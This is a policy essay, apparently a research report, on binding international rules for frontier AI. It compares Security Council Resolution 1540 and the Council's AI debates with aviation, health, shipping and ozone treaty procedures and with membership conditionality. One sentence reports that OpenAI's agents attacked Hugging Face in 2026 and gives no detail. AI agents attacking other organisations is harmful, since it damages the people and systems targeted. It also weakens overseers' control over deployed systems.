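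The United States has shown that a permanent member can disregard even a decision it voted for. In the 1960s it supported Council sanctions against Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain. In 1971 Congress passed a law that in effect allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite those sanctions. A federal appeals court in Washington held in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that Congress was entitled to do this, and the imports continued until 1977. The Council could not punish the breach, because the United States could veto any resolution against it.

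### Whether Resolution 1540 already covers AI

Resolution 1540 was aimed at smugglers and terrorists, but some of its language is broad enough to cover AI. It requires every state to have a law against non-state actors trying to develop biological weapons, whatever tools they use, and this includes a person who uses a chatbot to help design one. A government that knowingly gave a terrorist group access to a capable model for this purpose would also breach the resolution's ban on supporting such attempts.

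The resolution's requirements for the company that built the model are much less clear. An AI developer is a non-state actor, and states must forbid non-state actors to assist in making these weapons. But under criminal law, assistance usually has to be given knowingly. A company that releases a general-purpose model without testing it, and learns only afterwards that somebody misused it, would be hard to prosecute under most countries' laws on accomplices.

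The duty to control related materials may be more useful. A note to the resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. An item must also come under a relevant treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export control list, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. A lawyer could argue that the weights count as related materials while such an entry is in force, at least in the country that listed them, but the argument is weak without one.

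Even if Resolution 1540 is read broadly, it requires states only to have "appropriate" and "effective" controls, and each government decides what those words mean. The resolution sets no test for AI models and no deadline for developers to carry one out. It also leaves out most cyberattacks, any use of AI by states, and the loss of control over AI systems. It therefore supports action against people who misuse AI to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but it does not oblige the United States or China to stop the release of a dangerous model.

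### What a similar resolution on AI would have to say

A new resolution could follow the structure of Resolution 1540. The table lists the main provisions of 1540 beside those an AI version would probably need.

| Resolution 1540 | A resolution on frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Finds that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace | Finds that certain AI capabilities do so, such as expert help in making a pathogen |
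| Defines related materials through treaties and national control lists | Defines the models it covers, by training compute or test results, because no treaty does so yet |
| Requires laws that forbid non-state actors to obtain the weapons | Requires laws that make developers test these models and withhold any that fail |
| Requires physical protection, border checks and export controls | Requires protection of model weights and controls on transferring them |
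| Creates a committee of Council members that receives states' reports | Creates a committee with its own technical experts and a duty to report serious incidents |
| Leaves existing weapons treaties unchanged | Settles how far it applies to governments' own military models |

The definition of covered models would be the hardest part to keep current. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold by delegated act, but Security Council committees work by consensus, so any one of their 15 members can delay a decision. If a committee had to approve each new threshold, the list of covered models could soon be out of date. The Council could instead let technical experts set the threshold, but the permanent members would then give up some of the control that their veto normally guarantees.

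Most states have no frontier developer, but they would still have to apply the rules, because companies can rent computing power in many countries and anyone with the hardware can run a model whose weights are public. Rules that covered only the United States and China would encourage developers to move elsewhere. The strongest reason to use the Council is that it could remove that option by binding every state at once.

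### The Council's debates on AI

So far the Council has only discussed AI. It held its first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said at that meeting that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The United States convened a second meeting in December 2024, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired.

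By the next high-level debate, on 24 September 2025, the American government had changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's approving article *Kratsios On AI*. That December, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement avoids taking a position on governance because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

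France used its presidency of the Council to call a ministerial meeting on 23 September 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It took place two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose co-founder Clément Delangue spoke at the meeting. France argued that AI falls within the Council's mandate because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council would need this reasoning to make a finding under Article 39.

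Three of the speakers had specific requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) report:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
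- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, ways for states to verify one another's claims, and reporting of serious incidents.

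Bengio made the strongest call for binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged governments to establish binding international frameworks and rejected the companies' claim to be trapped in a race. In these accounts, neither executive asked the Council to use Chapter VII. Sharing incident reports and testing methods mainly requires coordination and may not need compulsory powers, but a duty to withhold a profitable model probably would.

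### What the United States, China and the other permanent members said

The United States refused. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios told the Council that it should help countries share good practices and build their own expertise rather than "establishing a global regulatory scheme". He added that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

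China sounded much more favourable. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework to be set up early and with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also said that states have the right to choose their own AI technology and criticised exclusive groupings that force countries to take sides. On 24 November, at a debate that Latvia convened on technology and conflict, he again backed the UN's central role. He warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

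This does not show that China supports binding rules from the Council, since a framework that rests on broad consensus is almost the opposite of one that the Council can impose with nine votes. China's complaints about technological barriers also fit its opposition to American limits on chip exports. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would call for more export controls, which China would probably accept only if they did not reinforce the American ones.

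Russia came closer to the American position on this point. Its representative said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international talks should proceed by consensus between governments (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). France called for common rules within the UN. Britain said it was working towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two permanent members therefore favour common rules of some kind, but at least two others would probably veto a binding version.

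Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that, at the November debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common verification methods and credible independent oversight. The institutional results were more modest. An informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security had met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' running report on the debate, *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

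### Why the Council has not gone further

*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) identifies five gaps in the Council's work on AI. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise, and it does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. With its existing mechanisms, it struggles to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI. It has not determined when AI counts as a threat to peace under Article 39. It has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

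The Article 39 gap matters most for binding rules, because the Council cannot use Chapter VII without finding a threat. An expert group could help close it by showing what a given model can do. But the Council found terrorism and weapons proliferation to be threats without any technical body to advise it, so political disagreement is probably the larger obstacle. The paper concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create even a dedicated committee or agenda item, and it recommends adapting existing tools.

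The paper also suggests that repeated debates may help form customary law, as governments keep endorsing ideas such as meaningful human control. This could work for principles that nobody opposes. It is less likely to work for limits on frontier models, because American officials have used the same debates to reject global regulation. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is normally not bound by it.

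As of late November 2026, no Council member appears to have circulated a draft resolution that would bind states on frontier AI. A General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI that month by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU objected to it. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, says that Russia wrote the draft and that the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and do not bind states.

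The talks on autonomous weapons show that a large majority can do little without binding powers. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules for such weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia and three others voted against and that China abstained. The following month, a conference in Geneva needed consensus to start negotiating and did not reach it.

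### What the veto leaves possible

No procedure gets around the veto on a binding decision. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. The General Assembly can recommend measures when the Council is deadlocked, but it cannot order them. Changing the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. A binding rule on frontier AI therefore needs every permanent member, including the United States and China, to vote for it or abstain.

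If the United States and China agreed on a rule and the other three permanent members let it pass, the Council could quickly extend it to all other states. Resolution 1540 came about in a similar way. The United States spent months negotiating the text with the other permanent members before most elected members saw it, and China secured the removal of a reference to intercepting ships. The threat of a veto can therefore weaken a text long before the vote. The United States and China have so far reached what the NYU Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

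A ban on helping non-state actors to build biological weapons with AI seems the most promising subject for a first resolution. Amodei asked for such an agreement. India raised the misuse of AI by terrorists at the November debate, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026), and all five permanent members have accepted the same principle for the weapons themselves. Unlike a limit on capabilities, the ban would not require either leading power to give up an advantage over the other. Agreeing on the wording is still difficult. In September 2026 the Council was preparing its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Although the statement creates no new duties of this kind, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), in its report of 11 September, mentions tense talks over the new language on technology.

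Such a resolution would also be unusually hard to undo. If the Council set no end date, repealing it would take a new decision, which any permanent member could veto. A later American president could not cancel it alone, unlike an executive order. Congress could still override it in American law, as it did with Rhodesian chrome. The United States would then be in breach of the Charter, but the Council could not realistically punish it.

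## Aviation, shipping, ozone and health rules that take effect unless states object

The Security Council can bind the United States or China only if that government votes in favour or abstains. Several technical treaties require less agreement. States ratify once, and a committee or a meeting of the parties then updates the rules without asking every parliament again. Helfer notes that many treaties and charters let a majority amend them. Governments seem to accept such powers more readily in particular treaties than as a general principle. He cites a 1985 UN review recording their strong objections when UN staff suggested that certain treaties should enter into force automatically, except for states that voted against them or opted out.

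States can opt out of new rules most easily in aviation. They can reject health rules only within a fixed period, and rejecting shipping rules may have little practical effect. The ozone treaty does not let them opt out of certain changes.

### Aviation standards and the right to file a difference

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. In Article 37 they promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. ICAO has written more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices for this purpose, on subjects from pilot licences to aircraft noise. A new standard takes effect in three steps:

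1. ICAO's Council, a body of 36 elected member states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote under Articles 54 and 90. Twenty-four governments can therefore make a rule for 193.
2. ICAO sends the standard to all members. It normally takes effect after three months or more, unless a majority of them register disapproval, which has never happened.
3. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply must notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. If the standard amends an earlier one, the state has 60 days. ICAO then informs the other members.

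A state can lawfully file a difference without anyone's permission, so a state that dissents keeps much of its freedom. Article 12 removes that freedom over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply without exception. For aviation, the high seas begin where territorial waters end, so they cover more than half of the earth's surface. States probably accepted this rule easily because none of them had sovereignty there to give up.

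A difference can also become uncomfortable for the state that maintains it. In November 2006 ICAO raised the age limit for most airline pilots from 60 to 65, but the United States kept its limit at 60. For about a year, foreign captains over 60 could fly into American airports while American captains of the same age had to retire. Congress adopted the higher limit in December 2007.

### Why states follow aviation standards anyway

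Some aviation standards solve coordination problems, like the radio frequency standards in Helfer's examples, and a state gains nothing by breaking them. Others cost money to follow, such as those that require hiring enough inspectors to check airlines. Article 33 gives states a reason to follow these too, because it requires other countries to recognise a state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. If a government lets its requirements fall below those standards, its airlines may no longer be able to fly abroad.

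ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999 and publishes the results. It gives each state a percentage score for how much of a working oversight system the state has in place. The world average has been a little below 70 per cent in recent years, although ICAO had aimed for 85 per cent in every state by 2026. The score measures the oversight system, not whether each aircraft meets each standard. Filed differences are an even less reliable guide to compliance. The United States publishes a long list, but ICAO's auditors have repeatedly found that many states have no proper procedure for identifying and reporting their differences, so a short list may only mean that nobody has checked.

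When auditors find a serious gap that a state does not fix, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern". It published one for Thailand in June 2015, because the Thai regulator had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration, which assesses foreign regulators itself, downgraded Thailand's rating. Airlines from a downgraded country may keep their existing American routes but cannot open new ones. Thailand set up a new regulator and certified its international airlines again. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

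The United States has also downgraded larger countries, including India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021, and both reformed their oversight to regain the higher rating. ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft. Its auditors report weaknesses to other governments, which decide whether to let the airlines in.

This pressure works less well on a state that has already lost much of its access to foreign airspace. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft that were still registered in other countries. The Chicago Convention forbids such dual registration. ICAO published a safety concern, but Russian airlines kept flying the aircraft at home and to countries that would accept them. Sanctions had already closed European and American airspace to them, so Russia had little more access to lose.

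### Health rules and the American rejection

The World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt regulations against the international spread of disease. Under its constitution, these bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a stated period. The International Health Regulations of 2005 cover 196 states, which must report a potential international health emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

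After the Covid-19 pandemic, governments negotiated amendments and adopted them by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee to help with implementation. States had until 19 July 2025 to refuse them.

The United States rejected the amendments one day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the amendments would give the WHO influence over American health policy. In response to such criticism, the WHO said the regulations give it no power to order lockdowns or other national measures. Several other governments, including Italy's and Israel's, also rejected the amendments, which took effect for the remaining states on 19 September 2025. The United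 States had already given notice that it was leaving the WHO, and it left in January 2026.

As its designers intended, the procedure required no ratifications, and one powerful objector could not delay the other states. But states can end up with different versions of the same rules. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the period for refusing later ones, so they still had 18 months to decide, while most other states had ten.

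States have also not always complied with the regulations they accepted. They were supposed to have basic systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks by 2012. By late 2014, 64 states said they had them, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not answered. The WHO has no penalty comparable to closing airports. Countries that report an outbreak promptly may even suffer for it, because others often restrict travel from them.

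An AI treaty with this kind of opt-out would spread rules quickly among willing states, but participation would still fall short if the United States or China refused.

### How tacit acceptance works in shipping

Shipping switched to a stronger procedure because the old one had failed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, six times between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, an explanation by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Early conventions usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept each change formally, and many governments neglected to do so.

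Tacit acceptance counts silence as agreement. The procedure for MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, works as follows:

1. The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopts an amendment to one of the treaty's technical annexes. This requires two-thirds of the parties that are present and voting.
2. The parties have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them do so, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
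3. If neither happens, the amendment takes effect six months later, or 16 months after adoption at the earliest.

Under the text in acts.co.za's *Article 16 Amendments*, a single party can still exempt itself by declaring in time that it does not accept an amendment, or that it must first give its express approval. As written, this resembles the WHO's opt-out.

The exemption is much weaker in practice because ships visit other countries. MARPOL requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. According to Thommessen's *IMO Net Zero Framework*, the proposed climate rules for shipping would apply to large ships that fly a party's flag or sail in a party's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The annex that would contain the rules has more than 100 parties, whose fleets make up 97 per cent of world tonnage. A state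 could exempt its ships from the new rules in its own waters, but would find it hard to keep them exempt on voyages to almost anywhere else.

The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. The country where a ship is registered, known as the flag state, is mainly responsible for punishing breaches. Port states can inspect a foreign ship's certificates and, under SOLAS, keep a dangerous ship from sailing. Since 1997, however, the IMO has had authority to vet how governments train, examine and certify seafarers.

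### The Net-Zero Framework and the vote of October 2025

For about fifty years, governments used tacit acceptance mostly for changes that few of them minded. The Net-Zero Framework was much more ambitious. International shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. The framework would set a yearly limit on greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy from ships' fuel. A ship above the limit would have to buy "remedial units", at an initial price of $100 or $380 per tonne depending on how far it exceeded the limit. The money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping, especially in developing countries.

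The committee approved the draft in April 2025 after Saudi Arabia called for a vote. According to UCL (2025), a university team that follows the talks, the result was 63 to 16, and a simple majority was enough. Another 24 states abstained. In *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), BIMCO, a shipowners' association, calls this support "less than impressive" and adds that the United States was not at the meeting. Formal adoption, which needed a two-thirds majority, was due in October.

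The United States spent the intervening months trying to prevent it. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues declared in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the country would accept no environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it. On 10 October, four days before the meeting, the administration issued a statement threatening governments that supported the framework with extra port fees, a ban on their ships entering American ports and sanctions on officials. It also threatened visa restrictions, according to *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025).

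At the meeting, the Americans also attacked the procedure. They asked for explicit acceptance, which would have required two-thirds of the parties to confirm in writing that they accepted the framework. They called this a "simple way" to deal with concerns about an unprecedented proposal, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and Brazil warned that explicit acceptance sometimes "does not work". The draft contained fixed dates that assumed entry into force after 16 months, so under a slower procedure some duties might have started before the rules became law, according to BIMCO.

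The committee adjourned without voting on the procedure or the framework. Offshore Energy reports that Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. On 17 October the motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas. A total of 127 delegations took part, so 21 abstained. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* lists some governments that changed position. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus had supported the draft in April but abstained in October, while China and India voted for the delay.

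It is hard to say how many votes the American threats changed. Some governments had their own worries about fuel prices, and more countries took part than in April, so the two votes involved different groups. But Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries that would suffer from American port fees, did not vote with the rest of the EU.

The opponents also had a serious legal argument. Several states doubted that a treaty on ship pollution could create a fund that collects large sums, though the IMO's lawyers advised that it could if the parties so decided. A government that ratified MARPOL gave general consent to technical updates of its annexes, but states could reasonably question whether that consent covers a worldwide charge on emissions. A two-thirds vote would have settled the question politically without satisfying the states that lost.

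### The 2026 talks and a weaker text

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The committee's spring meeting left the text unchanged but allowed governments to propose amendments. Both sides claimed this as a success. In Schuler (2026), *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, the State Department says its coalition opened the way to removing the carbon price, while other delegations say the framework remained the central text. The framework also survived another round of talks in September largely intact.

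The resistance returned in November, when a working group ended without an agreed text and several delegations argued that any mandatory payment fell outside the treaty annex. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that on 30 November, the first day of the committee's next meeting, the IMO reassigned the day reserved for the adoption vote to ordinary negotiations.

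The meeting closed on 4 December with an outline for a different legal text. The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The framework had two levels of emissions targets from the start. The outline begins with one and splits it into two later, without saying when or what the targets will be.
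- Shipping companies could meet their obligations by investing in projects to decarbonise shipping, instead of paying into the fund. They might even earn a return on these investments, so a company could profit from missing its target.

The original framework was technically still available as the December meeting was ending, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thought it increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged. Talks resume in April 2027, and the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said they would concern the new text.

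Observers disagree about whether most governments support the framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for blocking what most wanted, and Carbon Brief also counts most governments, including China's, as supporters. Schuler described two blocs of similar size in May. The October vote fits his description better, although some governments that voted for delay may still have favoured the framework.

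Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that sacrificing unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification, according to Gao (2026) in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Unity also matters in practice because the IMO depends on flag states to apply its rules. cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* cites an environmental campaigner at the talks who counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents. Those two countries register roughly a third of the world's tonnage. If a few more large registries had joined them, they could have formally objected and stopped the framework even after it was adopted.

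The United States treated the health and shipping rules differently, probably because opting out was more useful for the health rules. It could refuse the health amendments with a letter, so it had no need to stop other countries from adopting them. A refusal under MARPOL would not have spared American importers the cost of charges on foreign ships, so the administration tried to stop the framework for everyone. A rule that is hard to escape can therefore provoke more resistance before adoption than one that states can easily opt out of.

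### Ozone adjustments, which no party can refuse

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. All 198 parties, including the United States and China, have accepted a procedure in Article 2(9) that can bind them over their objection. It covers "adjustments", which tighten the timetable for a chemical that the protocol already controls:

1. The parties receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They base their decision on scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments, which expert panels update at least every four years.
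2. They must first try to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting. The majority must include more than half of the developing countries that vote and more than half of the other parties that vote.
4. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notification. There is no opt-out.

If 120 developing countries and 40 other parties vote, the adjustment needs 107 votes in total, including at least 61 from developing countries and 21 from the other parties. Neither China, which counts as a developing country under the protocol, nor the United States could block it alone. The EU's 27 members could block it by voting together against it, because they make up more than half of the 40 other parties.

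The parties have never forced such a vote and have adopted every adjustment by consensus, including some demanding ones. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. In 2007 another adjustment made the phase-out date for the chemicals that had replaced CFCs about ten years earlier.

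A voting rule can matter even if nobody uses it, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise. But consensus on ozone also had other causes. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, a multilateral fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Without these, the parties might have had to vote, and the losing side might have left, which Article 19 allows on one year's notice once a party has been bound for four years.

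The power does not extend to new chemicals. To control one, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. They used this slower route in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. China accepted that amendment in 2021 and the United States ratified it in 2022.

American courts do not automatically apply what the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American judges could enforce. But Congress had consented in advance to faster phase-out timetables. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own timetable whenever the protocol's becomes faster, which turns the international change into domestic law.

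### What an AI treaty would need before it could update itself

Each of these bodies updates rules under a treaty that states have already accepted. Frontier AI has no such treaty with the United States and China as parties, so tacit acceptance could not impose the first obligation on either of them. But once they had agreed to a treaty, tacit acceptance could keep its technical details current without another round of ratification. For example, a treaty might require developers to test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and let the parties lower that threshold later. If the parties used the same power to ban a type of training, they would invite the objection that opponents raised against the shipping levy.

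An update procedure also needs something that every party can measure in the same way. Governments can count tonnes of CFCs and calculate the emissions intensity of marine fuel, although the IMO took years to develop the methods for fuel and they are still incomplete. Training compute can also be counted, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure danger more directly, but their results depend on the tools a model may use, how skilfully the testers prompt it and how long they try, so two competent laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model.

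Governments have begun testing frontier models jointly through the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped set up, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) mentions. The paper describes global governance as fragmented and calls for widely accepted standards as soon as possible. Its contributors include people from Alibaba and Tencent, which suggests some Chinese interest in common standards. But China was not a founding member of the network, and joint exercises are far from a test that the US and Chinese governments would both let decide whether a company may release a model.

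Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) takes ICAO as a model for setting global AI standards, and later proposals for certifying national AI regulators borrow from aviation more directly. Microsoft wants industry standards to come first, with national laws and international rules building on them. This order would suit AI companies because they would have much influence over the standards, but it also reflects a real constraint. ICAO can audit a regulator because its members already agree on what a competent regulator does. Microsoft notes that states were more willing to make formal treaty commitments when they founded ICAO at the end of the Second World War.

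The table suggests what each procedure might update if a basic AI treaty existed.

| Model | What the parties could update | What a dissenting government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Testing methods and the format of incident reports | File a difference, at the risk that others stop recognising its test certificates |
| Health | Which incidents governments must report, and how soon | Refuse within a fixed period |
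| Shipping | Security requirements for models that companies offer in several countries | Exempt its developers at home, but not when they serve users in member states |
| Ozone | The compute threshold above which agreed duties apply | Comply or leave the treaty |

The aviation model seems the easiest to start with, since it requires the least of states that object while still putting some pressure on them. That pressure depends on foreign governments controlling access. Inspectors can reach an aircraft when it lands, but an AI model that a developer keeps for internal use would mostly escape scrutiny, as it does under the EU's AI Act. Countries could refuse a foreign company's AI services, but their own firms would then lose services they want.

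Of these models, only the ozone treaty's procedure can tighten a rule for both the United States and China without giving either a veto. The two governments accepted it for chemicals that their industries could replace. AI developers have no substitute for a more capable system, and either government might see a stricter threshold as a loss of military or economic advantage. They would probably insist on tighter limits on the power to change the rule, for example by letting the parties move the threshold only within a fixed range.

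The ICAO and MARPOL procedures are also too slow to keep up with new AI models. ICAO usually needs about two years to turn a proposal into a standard, and a MARPOL amendment takes effect at least 16 months after adoption. Ozone adjustments take effect faster once the parties have agreed, but the parties normally meet only once a year. An AI treaty would need more frequent meetings and shorter objection periods, and the shorter periods would give governments less time to consult their legislatures before a new rule bound them.

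## Conditions for joining an organisation or keeping access to a market

Conditionality makes membership, money or market access depend on adopting stated rules. It can put pressure even on states that have not ratified a treaty, whereas tacit acceptance can update a treaty only for states that have.

### Whether agreement under pressure counts as consent

The EU required Eastern European candidates to make treaty changes, which Helfer counts as consensual because they went through normal domestic procedures. He concedes they may look "less than voluntary", since some governments would not have acted without the prospect of membership. But his definition concerns only the formal act.

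This definition is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a parliament ratified a treaty, even though nobody can measure how free its members felt to refuse. The law of treaties makes a similar distinction. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of developing countries wanted to add economic and political pressure, but they accepted a separate declaration condemning it instead.

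The political scientist Lloyd Gruber gave the main counter-argument in *Ruling the World* (2000). When powerful states go ahead with an arrangement, they can remove the status quo that outsiders would have preferred. Suppose a country's trade is worth 10 to it. Its neighbours then form a bloc, which reduces the value to 6 if the country stays out and 8 if it joins. The country freely joins and gains 2, but it is still worse off than before the bloc existed. Helfer's test would miss this loss because it covers only whether the country's parliament approved.

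### What the EU asks of candidates

Since 1993 the EU has required candidates to have a stable democracy, a working market economy and the ability to apply all EU law, which now includes the AI Act. A candidate can ask for extra time to apply a particular law, but it had no vote when EU laws were passed. Accession talks divide the law into 35 chapters, 33 of which need negotiation. Every member state must agree to open or provisionally close a chapter, and every member state must ratify the final accession treaty.

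Montenegro has come furthest in accession talks. By the end of 2025 it had opened all 33 chapters and provisionally closed 12, including the one on digital policy. Albania had opened all of its chapters and closed none, while Serbia had opened 22 and closed two. Ukraine and Moldova formally began talks in June 2024, but Hungary's objections to Ukraine kept both from opening any chapters by the end of 2025. Turkey's talks have been stalled since 2018, and Georgia's government suspended its bid in late 2024. Accession could extend the AI Act to several more countries, but none of them has a leading AI developer.

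### Russia and the death penalty

Since 1994 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly has expected new members to stop executions at once and to ratify a protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime. Russia accepted this when it joined in February 1996, and promised to ratify within three years.

Russia executed dozens of prisoners later that year. After protests from the Assembly the executions stopped, and Russia signed the protocol in 1997, but its parliament never ratified it. Instead, Russia's Constitutional Court barred death sentences in 1999 until every region had jury trials. In 2009, when that condition was about to be met, the court extended the ban, citing among other things the commitments Russia had made on joining.

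Once Russia had joined, the Council of Europe had little left to offer it. In 2014 the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights over the annexation of Crimea. Russia boycotted the Assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its contributions, which caused a large budget shortfall. The Assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019. The organisation expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Although Russian politicians have called for executions to resume, the ban on them, which had been a condition of membership, was still in force at the end of 2025, mainly because a Russian court had adopted it.

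### Why conditions weaken after entry

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier study how Central and Eastern European countries adopted EU rules before joining. They argue that a government weighs the reward against the domestic burden of complying. It is more likely to comply when the conditions are clear and the reward is large and comes early, but it must believe both the threat to withhold the reward and the promise to deliver it. They found that membership conditions explained the adoption of EU rules much better than persuasion or imitation did. Candidates adopted few rules until the EU tied those rules to membership, and then adopted them quickly.

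Their argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *V* be the value of membership, *C* the cost of complying, *q* the chance of admission if the government complies and *r* the chance if it does not. The government complies when

*V* × (*q* − *r*) > *C*

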